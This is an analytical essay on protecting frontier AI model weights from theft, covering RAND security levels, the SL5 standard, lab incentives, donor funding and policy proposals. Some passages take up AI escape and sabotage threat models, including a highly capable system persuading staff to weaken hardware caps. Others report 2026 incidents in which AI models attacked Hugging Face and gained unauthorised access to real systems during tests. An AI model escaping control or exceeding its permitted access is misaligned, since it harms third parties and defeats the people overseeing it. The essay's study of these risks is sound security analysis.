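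Suppliers are a similar weakness. According to the standard, someone who alters a chip during manufacture could install a back door that bypasses every other protection. It recommends buying from several suppliers where possible and inspecting samples, including with X-rays. But few companies make advanced AI chips, and the US government's trusted factory programme is open only to government contractors. Even a lab with excellent security of its own might depend on hundreds of less secure firms.

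According to Gupta, Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access could slow development. Researchers who can no longer adjust code while it runs on the real model would have to test and sign each change first. The standard doesn't include an estimate of the delay, and its size matters because a 5% slowdown would be easy to justify, while a 50% slowdown might lose a lab its lead even if nobody stole its weights.

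The task force's plan reduces this burden by having a lab build the rooms and order the chips now, keep working normally, and accept the slower routine only when a model becomes dangerous enough. The burden may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the research, because the design gives them a place to run their own experiments on the isolated network. The plan's weak point is the decision to switch, because the six months of activation would come just when a lab is making its fastest progress and has the most to lose by slowing down. A lab that waits for clear proof of danger will start too late.

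SL5 also conflicts with selling a model. The public cannot reach anything on the isolated network, so a company that sells its best model has to keep copies somewhere less secure. SL5 could still protect the model between the end of training and release, when a stolen copy is worth most.

Partial progress also helps, though how much depends on the thief's priorities. If a lab moved from SL3 to SL4, a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal the weights, instead of a routine one. That might protect the third or fourth most advanced lab quite well. It would help the leading lab less if a government thought that lab's model was worth a billion-dollar operation, which is likely if the model can speed up AI research.

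Some people doubt that these protections would hold against an AI system far more capable than its guards. Such a system, whether it belonged to an attacker or was trying to escape from the lab itself, might find flaws that no human had considered, or persuade an employee to carry out a drive containing the weights. The bandwidth cap partly addresses this because it depends on hardware, and a narrow connection can't carry two terabytes in an afternoon however capable the system is. But the people who maintain the hardware can make mistakes, and the system could try to persuade them to weaken the cap.

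The objection is probably right about a vastly superior AI, but security may still be worth the effort before then. The models that labs expect in the next few years may be worth stealing, or able to attempt an escape, but unable to defeat every physical barrier. Security could hold during that stage and give people time to work on alignment. Someone who expects the stage to last five years should value the protection far more than someone who expects it to last five months, and the buildings and chips might not be ready within five months.

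## Will companies pay for security without outside pressure?

A lab that wants SL5 has to order the rooms and chips years before it needs them, and the obvious buyer is the company that owns the weights. If OpenAI and Anthropic would pay for that protection anyway, a donor who funds it changes little. If they would pay for only part of it, outside money and pressure matter most for the rest.

### Why a company would guard its own weights

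A frontier lab earns money by selling access to its models, and a competitor with a stolen copy could undercut it. Customers also give the lab confidential documents and code, and expect it to keep them safe. Many of the measures that protect this data also protect the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, describes reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold either weights or customer data. Investors care because so much money depends on the models. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A theft that cut this value by 1% would cost shareholders more than $8 billion.

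The best evidence that companies act on these reasons comes from Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped building most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work. Most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says it acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

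That is a large sacrifice for a company in a race. Anthropic presents it as its own initiative, but two earlier security failures may have helped prompt it. In March, Anthropic accidentally revealed information about Mythos Preview through a misconfigured website system, and later that month it exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Companies do respond to embarrassment, but that doesn't show how they handle failures that don't embarrass them.

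### When other people bear the harm

Shortly before Donald Trump's second term began, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why Security Comes First* that companies' own incentives to invest in security are not enough. A lab with lax security may never learn that Russian or Chinese hackers have copied its model, he wrote, and if it does learn, the public may not. The lab pays for its own security, but the country or the whole world may bear most of the harm from a theft. A lab that gets far ahead of the others on security may also slow its research and products, which helps its competitors.

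An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the person or organisation that decides. In an example with invented figures, a security programme would cost a lab $2 billion a year and cut the annual chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion. On average, the programme would save the lab $1 billion a year (10% of $10 billion), which is less than it costs, so the lab declines. But it would save society as a whole, including the lab, $5 billion a year (10% of $50 billion), which is $3 billion more than it costs.

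Let C be the programme's yearly cost, d the cut in the yearly chance of theft, F the lab's own loss from a theft and E everyone else's loss. The lab buys the programme if dF > C, while society gains from it if d(F + E) > C. With the figures above, a lab would turn down any programme costing between $1 billion and $5 billion a year, even though society would gain from it.

F is lower when thefts stay secret. Suppose $6 billion of the lab's $10 billion loss is damage to its reputation, which happens only if the theft becomes public, and half of all thefts never do. The lab's average loss per theft is then $7 billion, so the programme is worth only $0.7 billion a year to it. Anthropic (2026) counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident in its proposed rules for AI developers. That might make thefts harder to hide, but labs still couldn't report thefts they hadn't noticed.

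Competition raises the cost to a lab that acts alone. Suppose the stricter routine also slows the lab down, so that it loses $3 billion a year in sales to faster competitors. The programme now costs the lab $5 billion a year instead of $2 billion. Society loses much less, because the competitors gain most of what the lab loses. If every lab adopted the programme at once, none would lose sales to the others and the extra $3 billion would disappear. Each lab would still pay $2 billion to save $1 billion. An agreement among labs would remove the penalty for going first, but it would not by itself make them count harm to the public.

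The same arithmetic predicts that labs will protect themselves fairly well against criminals. Suppose that spending $200 million a year cuts the annual chance of a criminal theft by 10 percentage points, and that such a theft costs the lab $5 billion because the gang demands a ransom or sells the file. The lab saves an expected $500 million a year, so it buys the programme. Stopping a state costs far more and slows research, and a state that secretly uses its copy for espionage takes no customers from the lab. So for thefts by states, C is high and F may be low, even though E could be enormous.

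The answer depends on F, which is hard to estimate. In the original example, the lab would pay without outside pressure if it expected a theft to cost it more than $20 billion, a little over 2% of OpenAI's value in March 2026. That is not an absurd figure. But a lab that releases a better model every few months may expect to stay ahead of a thief whose copy never improves. Someone who thinks a theft would ruin the company should predict that it will buy much more security than Brundage expects.

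Both companies were still at or just below SL3 in December 2026, which fits Brundage's prediction. But SL3 is much easier to reach than SL5, and even a lab with perfect incentives could not have built SL5 quickly. The labs' plans are a better test of his prediction, because a company that meant to reach SL5 would need to be preparing for it now.

### What companies have promised

On AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the published safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as they stood after May 2025. He concluded that the companies planned for only SL3 or SL4 security, even for powerful AI. Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 protection for systems that almost fully automate AI research, but stressed that this was only a recommendation. OpenAI described a "High" security standard without naming the attackers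 it should stop, and left a stricter standard for later. Anthropic promised a future standard that would stop theft by state-level attackers, but had not yet specified it.

Stein-Perlman's explanation is that SL5 would slow a company down, so a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive, though he allows that it might win favour with the US government. Companies might still adopt it if each could see that the others had. But a lab cannot easily prove its security level, so its competitors will reasonably worry that it is cutting corners. This is partly because the evidence would help thieves. Anthropic, for example, leaves details out of the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences.

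All three policies also allowed the company to weaken its safeguards, or not adopt them, if competitors did not provide similar ones. OpenAI set the strictest conditions, including that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined such policies from twelve companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which they warned could let standards slip across the industry. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

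Anthropic publishes its changes and its reasons, so its record is the easiest to follow. Its policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version. He added that if many insiders can steal from a lab, so can the many outsiders able to hack an insider's account.

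Anthropic's explanation concerned the dangers that ASL-3 covers. For biological weapons, the company feared that many people would use a model without its safeguards, and thought they were more likely to do this by tricking the safeguards than by stealing the model. For AI that speeds up AI research, it worried that the model would sabotage the company from within. The argument is reasonable for terrorists and hobbyists, but it does not address Aschenbrenner's fear that a state would steal a research model.

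The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can double the pace of AI progress, but says it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the old policy had presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

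Some promises remain, and they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors, and delay as needed until it does |
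| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Stein-Perlman's problem applies to the second promise, because a company that cannot see its competitors' security will rarely have strong evidence that their security is good.

Anthropic's defence of the rewrite is close to Brundage's argument. It wrote that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) said that it could meet ASL-3 on its own but that the higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and it cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible". So at least one company says openly that it will not buy the most expensive protection alone.

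But companies have an interest in calling an unwelcome expense impossible. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "could do a lot more", Gupta reports. An Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, writing in a personal capacity, saw no plausible way to make the weights safe from state-backed thieves within two years except by pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. If he is right, the lost time would be a much greater loss than any security budget. He also credited the old policy with pushing the company to build up its security team faster, so a voluntary target can change what a company does, at least when it is within reach.

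Anthropic has also gone a little further than the pessimistic prediction. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, it lets only approved programs run, a measure that RAND places at SL4. Its cap on outgoing data is a step towards that level, though the cap works through the network rather than the hardware that SL4 requires. Anthropic has also tried a much stricter way of working. It had planned to finish the first phase of a mock secure research environment by 15 May 2026, but postponed this to 30 September to concentrate on ordinary hardening, which it expected to improve safety more. In October it reported that it had built prototypes of isolated environments and run work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not focused on physical protection to match, but planned to start running models in isolated environments soon.

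That is real preparation, and the company is paying for it. It could produce the best evidence yet on how much SL5 slows researchers down. But the schedule is tight. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends that a developer have security near SL4 at about that point. Its main hardening goal is due on 1 July 2027, and it describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

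### After the agent incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Nobody had stolen any model weights, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's security failures were now public.

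Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It built a program that detects a model's attempts to break out of a test, blocks them and alerts a human. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests into stronger isolation and stopped the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must now commit to practices such as checking before every test that the environment has no internet access. OpenAI published its own plans to improve security around such models, along with an independent review by METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

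Most of these changes are meant to contain a lab's own models. Some may also hinder a thief, but the measures that matter most for theft, such as blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, are part of the hardening effort Anthropic began in April. By Anthropic's own dates, the transfer of 150 engineers came before the incidents, so it was not a response to them, although ITPro lists it among the August announcements. Anthropic does say that the incidents made better security more urgent than it had believed and that it is redoubling its efforts. The incidents' effect on the protection of weights may take longer to show.

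The incidents also showed that one company's public failure can lead another to discover the same problem. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a follow-up congressional letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. A theft that a lab never notices can't prompt other labs to check their logs.

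### Would donated work replace what companies do anyway?

In September 2026 a forum writer drew a lesson from the Hugging Face incident for people who fund or do AI safety work. The writer argued that companies spend on safety only while it is commercially worthwhile, so if a charity supplies some of that work, the company spends less and the total stays about the same. For example, if a lab would spend $100 million on monitoring tools and a charity gives it $10 million worth of suitable ones, the lab may spend $90 million and put the rest into something else, perhaps making its models more capable.

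The writer's second argument was that visible incidents cause public alarm, which makes companies, governments and voters more willing to act. Preventing small visible incidents therefore removes some of the pressure that would later have led to safety work or regulation. As long as AI systems are not capable enough for an incident to become a takeover, this prevention work is at worst slightly harmful. The writer recommended funding policy advocacy, ways to verify treaties and ambitious research that companies have little reason to do, and thought the Hugging Face incident had made both arguments much more important.

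The first argument applies well to SL3. Companies already pay for most of that protection, so charitable money spent on it would largely replace their own. The argument applies less well to defences against states, where companies will spend too little if the externality argument is right. A donor's work on those defences might even change what a company buys. In the earlier example, the lab rejects the $2 billion programme because it is worth only $1 billion to the lab. If publicly funded engineers found a way to run the same programme for $0.9 billion, the lab would adopt it, and society would get $5 billion of protection a year. Cutting the cost to only $1.5 billion would change nothing unless something else also pushed the lab to act. So a donor needs to know roughly how much a measure's cost exceeds its value to the company.

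The second argument is weaker for weight theft than for escaped agents. Preventing a theft that nobody would have noticed doesn't remove a warning. Criminal thefts are more likely to become public, but companies have the most reason to prevent those themselves. Theft is also a very harmful way to get a warning, because a lab can't get a stolen file back, whereas OpenAI could stop its agents after the attack on Hugging Face.

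Companies spend more after a visible failure, which partly corrects their earlier neglect. An undetected theft prompts no such correction, so a lab could spend too little for years and take the lack of known thefts as proof that its defences work. Tools for detecting theft are therefore unusually useful, because they would both help the victim and give other labs a reason to worry. One such tool is a decoy. The version history of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to plant fake model weights on the company's systems as bait for intruders.

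In the earlier example, better detection would still not make the programme worth its cost to the lab. If every theft became public, the lab's average loss would rise from $7 billion to the full $10 billion, and the programme would be worth $1 billion a year to the lab, half of what it costs.

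## Who funds and does the work, and is it still neglected?

Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, tried to count the people who work on lab security and the problems closest to it. She had published her results by mid-February 2026 as *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. She calls the investigation relatively shallow and says the opinions are her own, not the funder's.

### How many people work on it

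Chaver listed the organisations working on each problem and estimated how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. She then picked five problems she thought were important and short of people. The table splits her first problem, securing models, into theft and tampering, as her figures do, and adds three areas she left off the shortlist.

| Problem | Examples of the work | Estimated contributors | On the shortlist? |
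|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and training methods | Putting SL5 into practice, rules that require high security at labs | 30–40 | Yes |
| Tampering with models | Filtering training data, studying how a saboteur might strike during development | 30–50 | Yes |
| Unauthorised use of powerful models | Identity checks on customers, ways to stop a stolen model from running at scale | 2–10 | Yes |
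| Checking what large data centres compute | Equipment that verifies training and other jobs | 20–30 | Yes |
| Getting work out of AI systems nobody fully trusts | Narrow permissions for AI workers, monitoring inside the lab | 5–15 | Yes |
| AI systems running without oversight | Watching networks and chip use, response plans | 1–5 | Yes |
| Testing models' hacking ability | Standard tests, decoys that attract AI attackers | 70–80 | No |
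| Securing code that AI writes | Automated review, mathematical proofs that code is correct | 120–150 | No |
| Protecting critical infrastructure | Rewriting its software in a safer programming language | 150–200 | No |

Chaver gives a total of about 120 people across the six shortlisted problems, close to the sum of the row midpoints, 119. Many of them work on these problems only part-time, so she puts the full-time equivalent at 40 to 60. If the same ratio holds for theft, its 30 to 40 contributors are equivalent to roughly 10 to 20 full-time people.

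She thinks money, people and attention are relatively plentiful for protecting critical infrastructure, testing models' hacking ability, and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. She expects the US government and a fund set up by OpenAI to put more into defending society against AI-assisted hacking. But she thinks hardly anyone outside the AI safety community will work on containing AI systems that escape control.

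Chaver's figures are low partly because she counted only people who had significantly advanced the work with existential risk in mind, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. An Nvidia engineer who builds memory protection for banks would probably not qualify, although labs may come to rely on it. She also says she probably missed independent and non-public research. A looser definition gives a much larger number. The training programme MATS says that work on SL5 has brought together more than 100 security engineering specialists from the labs, US intelligence and elsewhere, though most of them presumably had other jobs. Depending on the definition, the same work might count as 15 people, 35 or more than 100.

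Whichever number is right, the field has grown. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser thought 3 to 15 specialists would be enough, and Chaver's estimate for theft alone is now at or above the top of that range. But Zabel and Muehlhauser were estimating the need at the time, before any lab had a model that a state would spend $10 million to steal.

### What donors have paid for

The largest published gifts connected to weight security went to RAND, and its president, Jason Matheny, could spend them as he chose. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, first gave $5.5 million for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. It gave another $10.5 million in October 2023, part of which went to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). It gave a further $2.5 million for the same two purposes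 as the first gift (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024*). Matheny allocated a later $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*).

The four gifts total $24.5 million. Only part of this can have gone to research on model weights, and the amount is unknown, since most of the stated purposes are much broader. Matheny did take a personal interest in the subject. RAND's 2024 study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists him as a co-author of its interim version.

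Donors have also paid for hardware. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors on their giving, ran a grant round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. These mechanisms would let a chip enforce agreed rules, or prove that it had followed them, without revealing the owner's data. The money came from Tallinn, Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, according to *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the total at $4.1 million. One recipient, Earendil, got $778,000 for its Security Layers Project (Longterm Wiki, *General support of Security Layers Project*). Longterm Wiki also lists a separate $500,000 grant to the company Saturn Data to build prototypes.

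FlexHEGs might make a stolen file harder to use, because a chip could block it or run it only with a safety filter. In the earlier formula, this would raise B, the chance of a good outcome after a theft, but not lower p, the chance of the theft. Coefficient Giving's *Key problems in AI infrastructure* describes the idea as quite early-stage and says it may require major changes to chip designs. FlexHEGs also wouldn't hinder a thief who already owned enough ordinary chips.

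A much larger grant relates only indirectly to weight security. Open Philanthropy recommended $10.9 million over two years for the OpenMined Foundation to use secure enclaves in testing frontier models, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. The grant is meant to support evaluations, but labs need similar technology to keep weights secret while a chip is using them.

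The SL5 Task Force's funding is harder to determine. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that used to host the task force, received a $400,000 grant made on Tallinn's behalf in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Institute for Security and Technology* lists no purpose for the money, which may have gone to the institute's other work.

These sums are small compared with what the same donors give to AI safety overall. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and other routes into the field, says it raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, about twice the four RAND gifts combined. In 2025, about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

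The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the results of a simulation of how the fund's advisers would spend an extra $15 million in 2025. RAND would have received $360,000 and METR $1.21 million. This is weak evidence about the value of extra funding for weight security, because the advisers were judging whole organisations and RAND works on many other things.

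### From a report to a working defence

Chaver describes three steps by which this kind of research could make a lab safer. First, a policy research organisation such as RAND defines a goal and proposes ways to reach it. Next, engineers turn the proposals into something a lab could use. Finally, labs adopt it, either by buying it or because it becomes an industry standard or a law requires it.

RAND's security levels are her main example of the first step. She writes that the 2024 study became a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic, at least, has adopted the vocabulary, since its advice to the industry refers to SL4. Companies have adopted much less of the protection, since the Financial Times' sources put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Adopting a scale takes little effort because a company can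 cite SL4 in a recommendation without building any of the protection it requires.

Even so, the vocabulary has been useful. Reporters and former officials can now say that a lab falls short of SL3, and engineers can write requirements for a named level, as RAND's own SL3 plan and the SL5 standard do. It is hard to know how much of that would have happened without RAND, since a government agency might eventually have written a similar scale.

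Another of Chaver's examples has gone further. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, was the first to promote having AI chips verify their own location, which would help enforce export rules. The Trump administration later mentioned the idea in its AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. This was easier than reaching SL5, which would require each lab to change how its researchers work, because one chip maker could add the feature to a product it was already selling.

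The SL5 Task Force was set up for the middle step. While it was based at the Institute for Security and Technology, it had about 50 participants in two groups, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. One group, made up of executives from labs, data centres, chip companies and government, looked for obstacles. The other, a technical group, worked on machines, networks, software, suppliers and staff. The project is now a separate organisation called Security Level 5. Its chief executive, Lisa Thiergart, founded the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety nonprofit.

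According to MATS, Security Level 5 is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. One topic it offers trainees is how an air-gapped network affects researchers' productivity. A good measurement would fill an important gap, since the standard contains no estimate of how much SL5 would slow a lab down. Companies might also trust it more than an estimate from a policy institute, since their own staff would have helped produce it.

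Startups can take on the engineering too. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells red-teaming, model testing, security assessments and audits to labs and governments. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-authored RAND's 2024 study, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Chaver is enthusiastic about such companies because they must persuade customers to use what they make, whereas a research group can publish a design that no lab ever tries.

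But a startup can sell only what someone will buy, and Chaver warns of a large gap between current demand and SL5. A lab may pay this year for an audit or a tool that monitors its cloud accounts. It has little reason to buy equipment it would switch on only in an emergency several years away. Investors who want a return will therefore tend to fund companies that sell audits and monitoring tools. Chaver thinks a startup still helps when its early product makes the eventual defence cheaper or better. For example, a company might sell labs a modest limit on outgoing data and improve the hardware with each generation.

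For equipment with no customers yet, she suggests two other arrangements. A nonprofit could develop the technology and give it away, or a donor could hire a consultancy, such as Amodo Design, to build a prototype from a specification. Officials could inspect the prototype, and a larger company could later manufacture it. Either arrangement would need funding from a donor or a government.

### What experts would pay for first

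In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) tried to rank such projects more systematically. The group came from Irregular, RAND, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research and several other organisations. They interviewed senior experts and then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities for importance. Seven more experts judged how hard each would be. The group combined importance, effort and how much others were already doing into a cost-effectiveness score. This score is close to the framework of scale, tractability and neglectedness, although nobody measured any of the three.

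The two rankings are very different, with only two priorities on both lists: sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a chip uses them came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth, but neither was among the ten most cost-effective priorities. The three most cost-effective were an online collection of trusted guidance, specifications for expert red-teaming, and plans for responding to incidents. Government-supported background checks for lab staff came tenth.

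Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* explains that the most cost-effective items lay foundations for the field, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. This is useful advice for a donor with $100,000, but less useful for one with $20 million, because small projects such as a website or a glossary cannot use that much money. Dividing importance by effort favours small, easy tasks over large, difficult ones such as protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service.

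Irregular also had a stake in the answers. Its employees helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the company sells red-teaming, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this in detail, and RAND showed the disclosure to the independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. That makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but people who test security for a living may still sincerely overrate testing. With only 14 scorers, a few enthusiasts could move an item several places.

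### Why money alone is not enough

Chaver thinks a lack of experienced people is the main constraint on the shortlist. It needs mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, large cloud companies or national security agencies, engineers who know the hardware and software AI runs on, and people who can write standards and win support for them. Engineers who build defences should work with people who know how a state's hackers would attack, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the defences work.

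Few people have such experience, and training newcomers takes time. The MATS stream led by Thiergart and two colleagues asks for at least three years of security or infrastructure engineering, or comparable experience, and a record of leading projects. Experience in AI research is preferred but not required. Heron, an organisation that Chaver recommends for career advice, runs a four-month remote programme in which experienced security professionals work in small teams with AI security researchers, according to the listing for the *Heron AI Security Fellowship*. Other programmes take on smaller questions. On SPAR, which matches people with research mentors, a RAND researcher working in a personal capacity offered a project on whether an AI chip's radio signals, power use or sounds could reveal the text a model is producing.

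When a nonprofit recruits from a lab's own security team, the lab loses an engineer, which partly defeats the purpose. The move may still be worthwhile if the engineer would otherwise spend all day on urgent fixes and could now work on defences the lab will need in three years. Hiring someone from a cloud company or an intelligence agency has a clearer benefit for AI safety, though the previous employer still loses a skilled employee.

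Coefficient Giving seems to lack leaders more than money. It says that some important problems still need someone to take responsibility for them, and the first group in its new incubator will work on AI security. Participants will receive roughly their current salary, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they study a problem and write a proposal. *Navigators Incubator* describes the ideal outcome as a project that could grow to $10 million or more, though Coefficient Giving does not guarantee that it will fund the result. Still, a funder that pays people for up to two years to design such large projects probably has more money available than good projects to spend it on.

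The case for working in lab security is therefore stronger than the case for donating to it. A security engineer who can lead a team may allow funders to spend millions of dollars that are already available, while a small donor would mostly add to the unspent money. A small donation could do more by supporting a project that large funders have overlooked, or by paying the salary of a capable person who doesn't fit an existing programme.

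### Counting the companies' own staff

Chaver's estimate cannot include everyone whose job is to protect weights, because Anthropic alone reassigned about 150 engineers in its hardening effort, more people than she counted across the whole shortlist.

Suppose each full-time person costs $300,000 a year (an invented figure). Chaver counts 10 to 20 people working full-time on theft, who would cost $3 million to $6 million a year, so an extra $1 million would raise the total by 17% to 33%. Anthropic's 150 engineers would cost another $45 million if they stayed in their new roles for a year. If they are included, the same $1 million would add only about 2%. Counting one company's temporary transfer therefore makes the problem look roughly a tenth as neglected, even without the permanent security teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

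The relevant number of people depends on which attacker the donor wants to stop. Company engineers do most of the work needed to reach SL3, so a donor who funds more of it adds to a large total. Few of those engineers work on SL5. According to Coefficient Giving's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the labs' security teams want better protection but are trying not to slow development, which rules out much of what SL5 requires. The relevant total for SL5 is closer to Chaver's 10 to 20 people, plus the staff of efforts such as Anthropic's prototype isolated environments.

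That total has probably risen since her count. The first SL5 standard came out in March 2026 and RAND's plan for SL3 in August. Even if the number of people working full-time to prevent theft had doubled, it would be only 20 to 40, fewer than a single company can move to security in one spring. On these figures, preparation for SL5 is still neglected.

Even fewer people work on stopping stolen models from being used, with 2 to 10 contributors in Chaver's table. The flexHEG grants make that range look a little low, though she may have counted some of the recipients under checking what data centres compute. The small number could mean that people have overlooked the problem, or that they have considered it and doubt that anything added to a chip could hold out against a state that owns the chip. In the second case, doubling the number of people would solve very little of the problem, and the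 low headcount would be a poor reason to fund the work.

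## What has the AI safety community asked governments to do about lab security?

Governments can influence lab security in ways that donors and companies can't. Intelligence services know how foreign hackers work, defence ministries can refuse to buy from suppliers with poor security, and legislatures can impose fines. The AI safety community has made most of its requests in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

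National security think tanks, law firms and members of Congress also work on lab security, and they overlap with the AI safety community. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), for example, mostly studies defence but has an AI Safety and Stability Project. RAND did military research for decades before AI safety donors paid for some of its work on AI.

### What advocates want

The most detailed requests are for technical standards. RAND's plan for SL3 and the SL5 Task Force's standard both adapt security rules that the US government already publishes, so an agency could adopt them without starting from scratch. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, explains why the existing rules don't fit AI training clusters. Operators guard an ordinary data centre mainly at its edge, where traffic enters and leaves,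 but most of the traffic in a training cluster passes between chips inside, too fast for the usual inspection tools. A long training run also saves regular checkpoints so it can resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and current standards do too little to protect it.

The think tank recommends writing an "overlay" that adapts NIST's strictest general controls to AI. Until one exists, each lab has to invent its own rules, and outsiders have no consistent way to assess them. The analysis covers only data centres that a single company owns and uses for training, so it leaves out the harder problem of protecting a model while customers use it.

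Other requests are for help from intelligence agencies. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), Janet Egan argues that companies on their own lack the threat intelligence to defend themselves against sophisticated states. She wants the government to help data centre operators as well as the labs. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues suggested that agencies could also vet staff. An agency that breaks into foreign networks could also try to steal a lab's weights, with the lab's permission. That would give the lab better evidence of which attacks would work than RAND's estimates do.

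Advocates have asked for public money too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund new work on securing AI hardware and its supply chain. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, written by a fellow of an AI safety policy programme and published by the Federation of American Scientists, made a broader proposal. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would lead a research consortium in which the government paid for staff, companies supplied models and computing credits, and universities supplied researchers. A fellowship with its own small grants would cost about $40 million a year. That is more than all four of the RAND gifts described earlier, but protecting weights would be only one of many subjects.

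The same memo suggests that the government promise to buy certain technologies, such as secure environments for large training runs, if someone succeeds in building them. It argues that companies fail to coordinate on such defences without a clear sign of demand. Chaver found that security startups lack a paying customer for SL5 equipment, and this promise would give them one.

Support for legal requirements has been more cautious. Egan wrote that mandatory requirements might "ultimately be needed". *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the American Security Project, a national security think tank, points out that data centres are not on the government's list of critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. The think tank is mainly worried that an attack could shut the data centres down, but an agency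 with those responsibilities could also deal with theft.

These requests would affect a lab's decisions differently. In the earlier example, a security programme cost a lab $2 billion a year and was worth only $1 billion to it. A published standard would save the lab some design work but otherwise do little to close the $1 billion gap. A government contract would close the gap if it earned the lab more than $1 billion a year and went only to labs with the programme. A subsidy of that size would also close it, as would a fine that the lab expected to cost it as much.

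### The AI Action Plan and the bills in Congress

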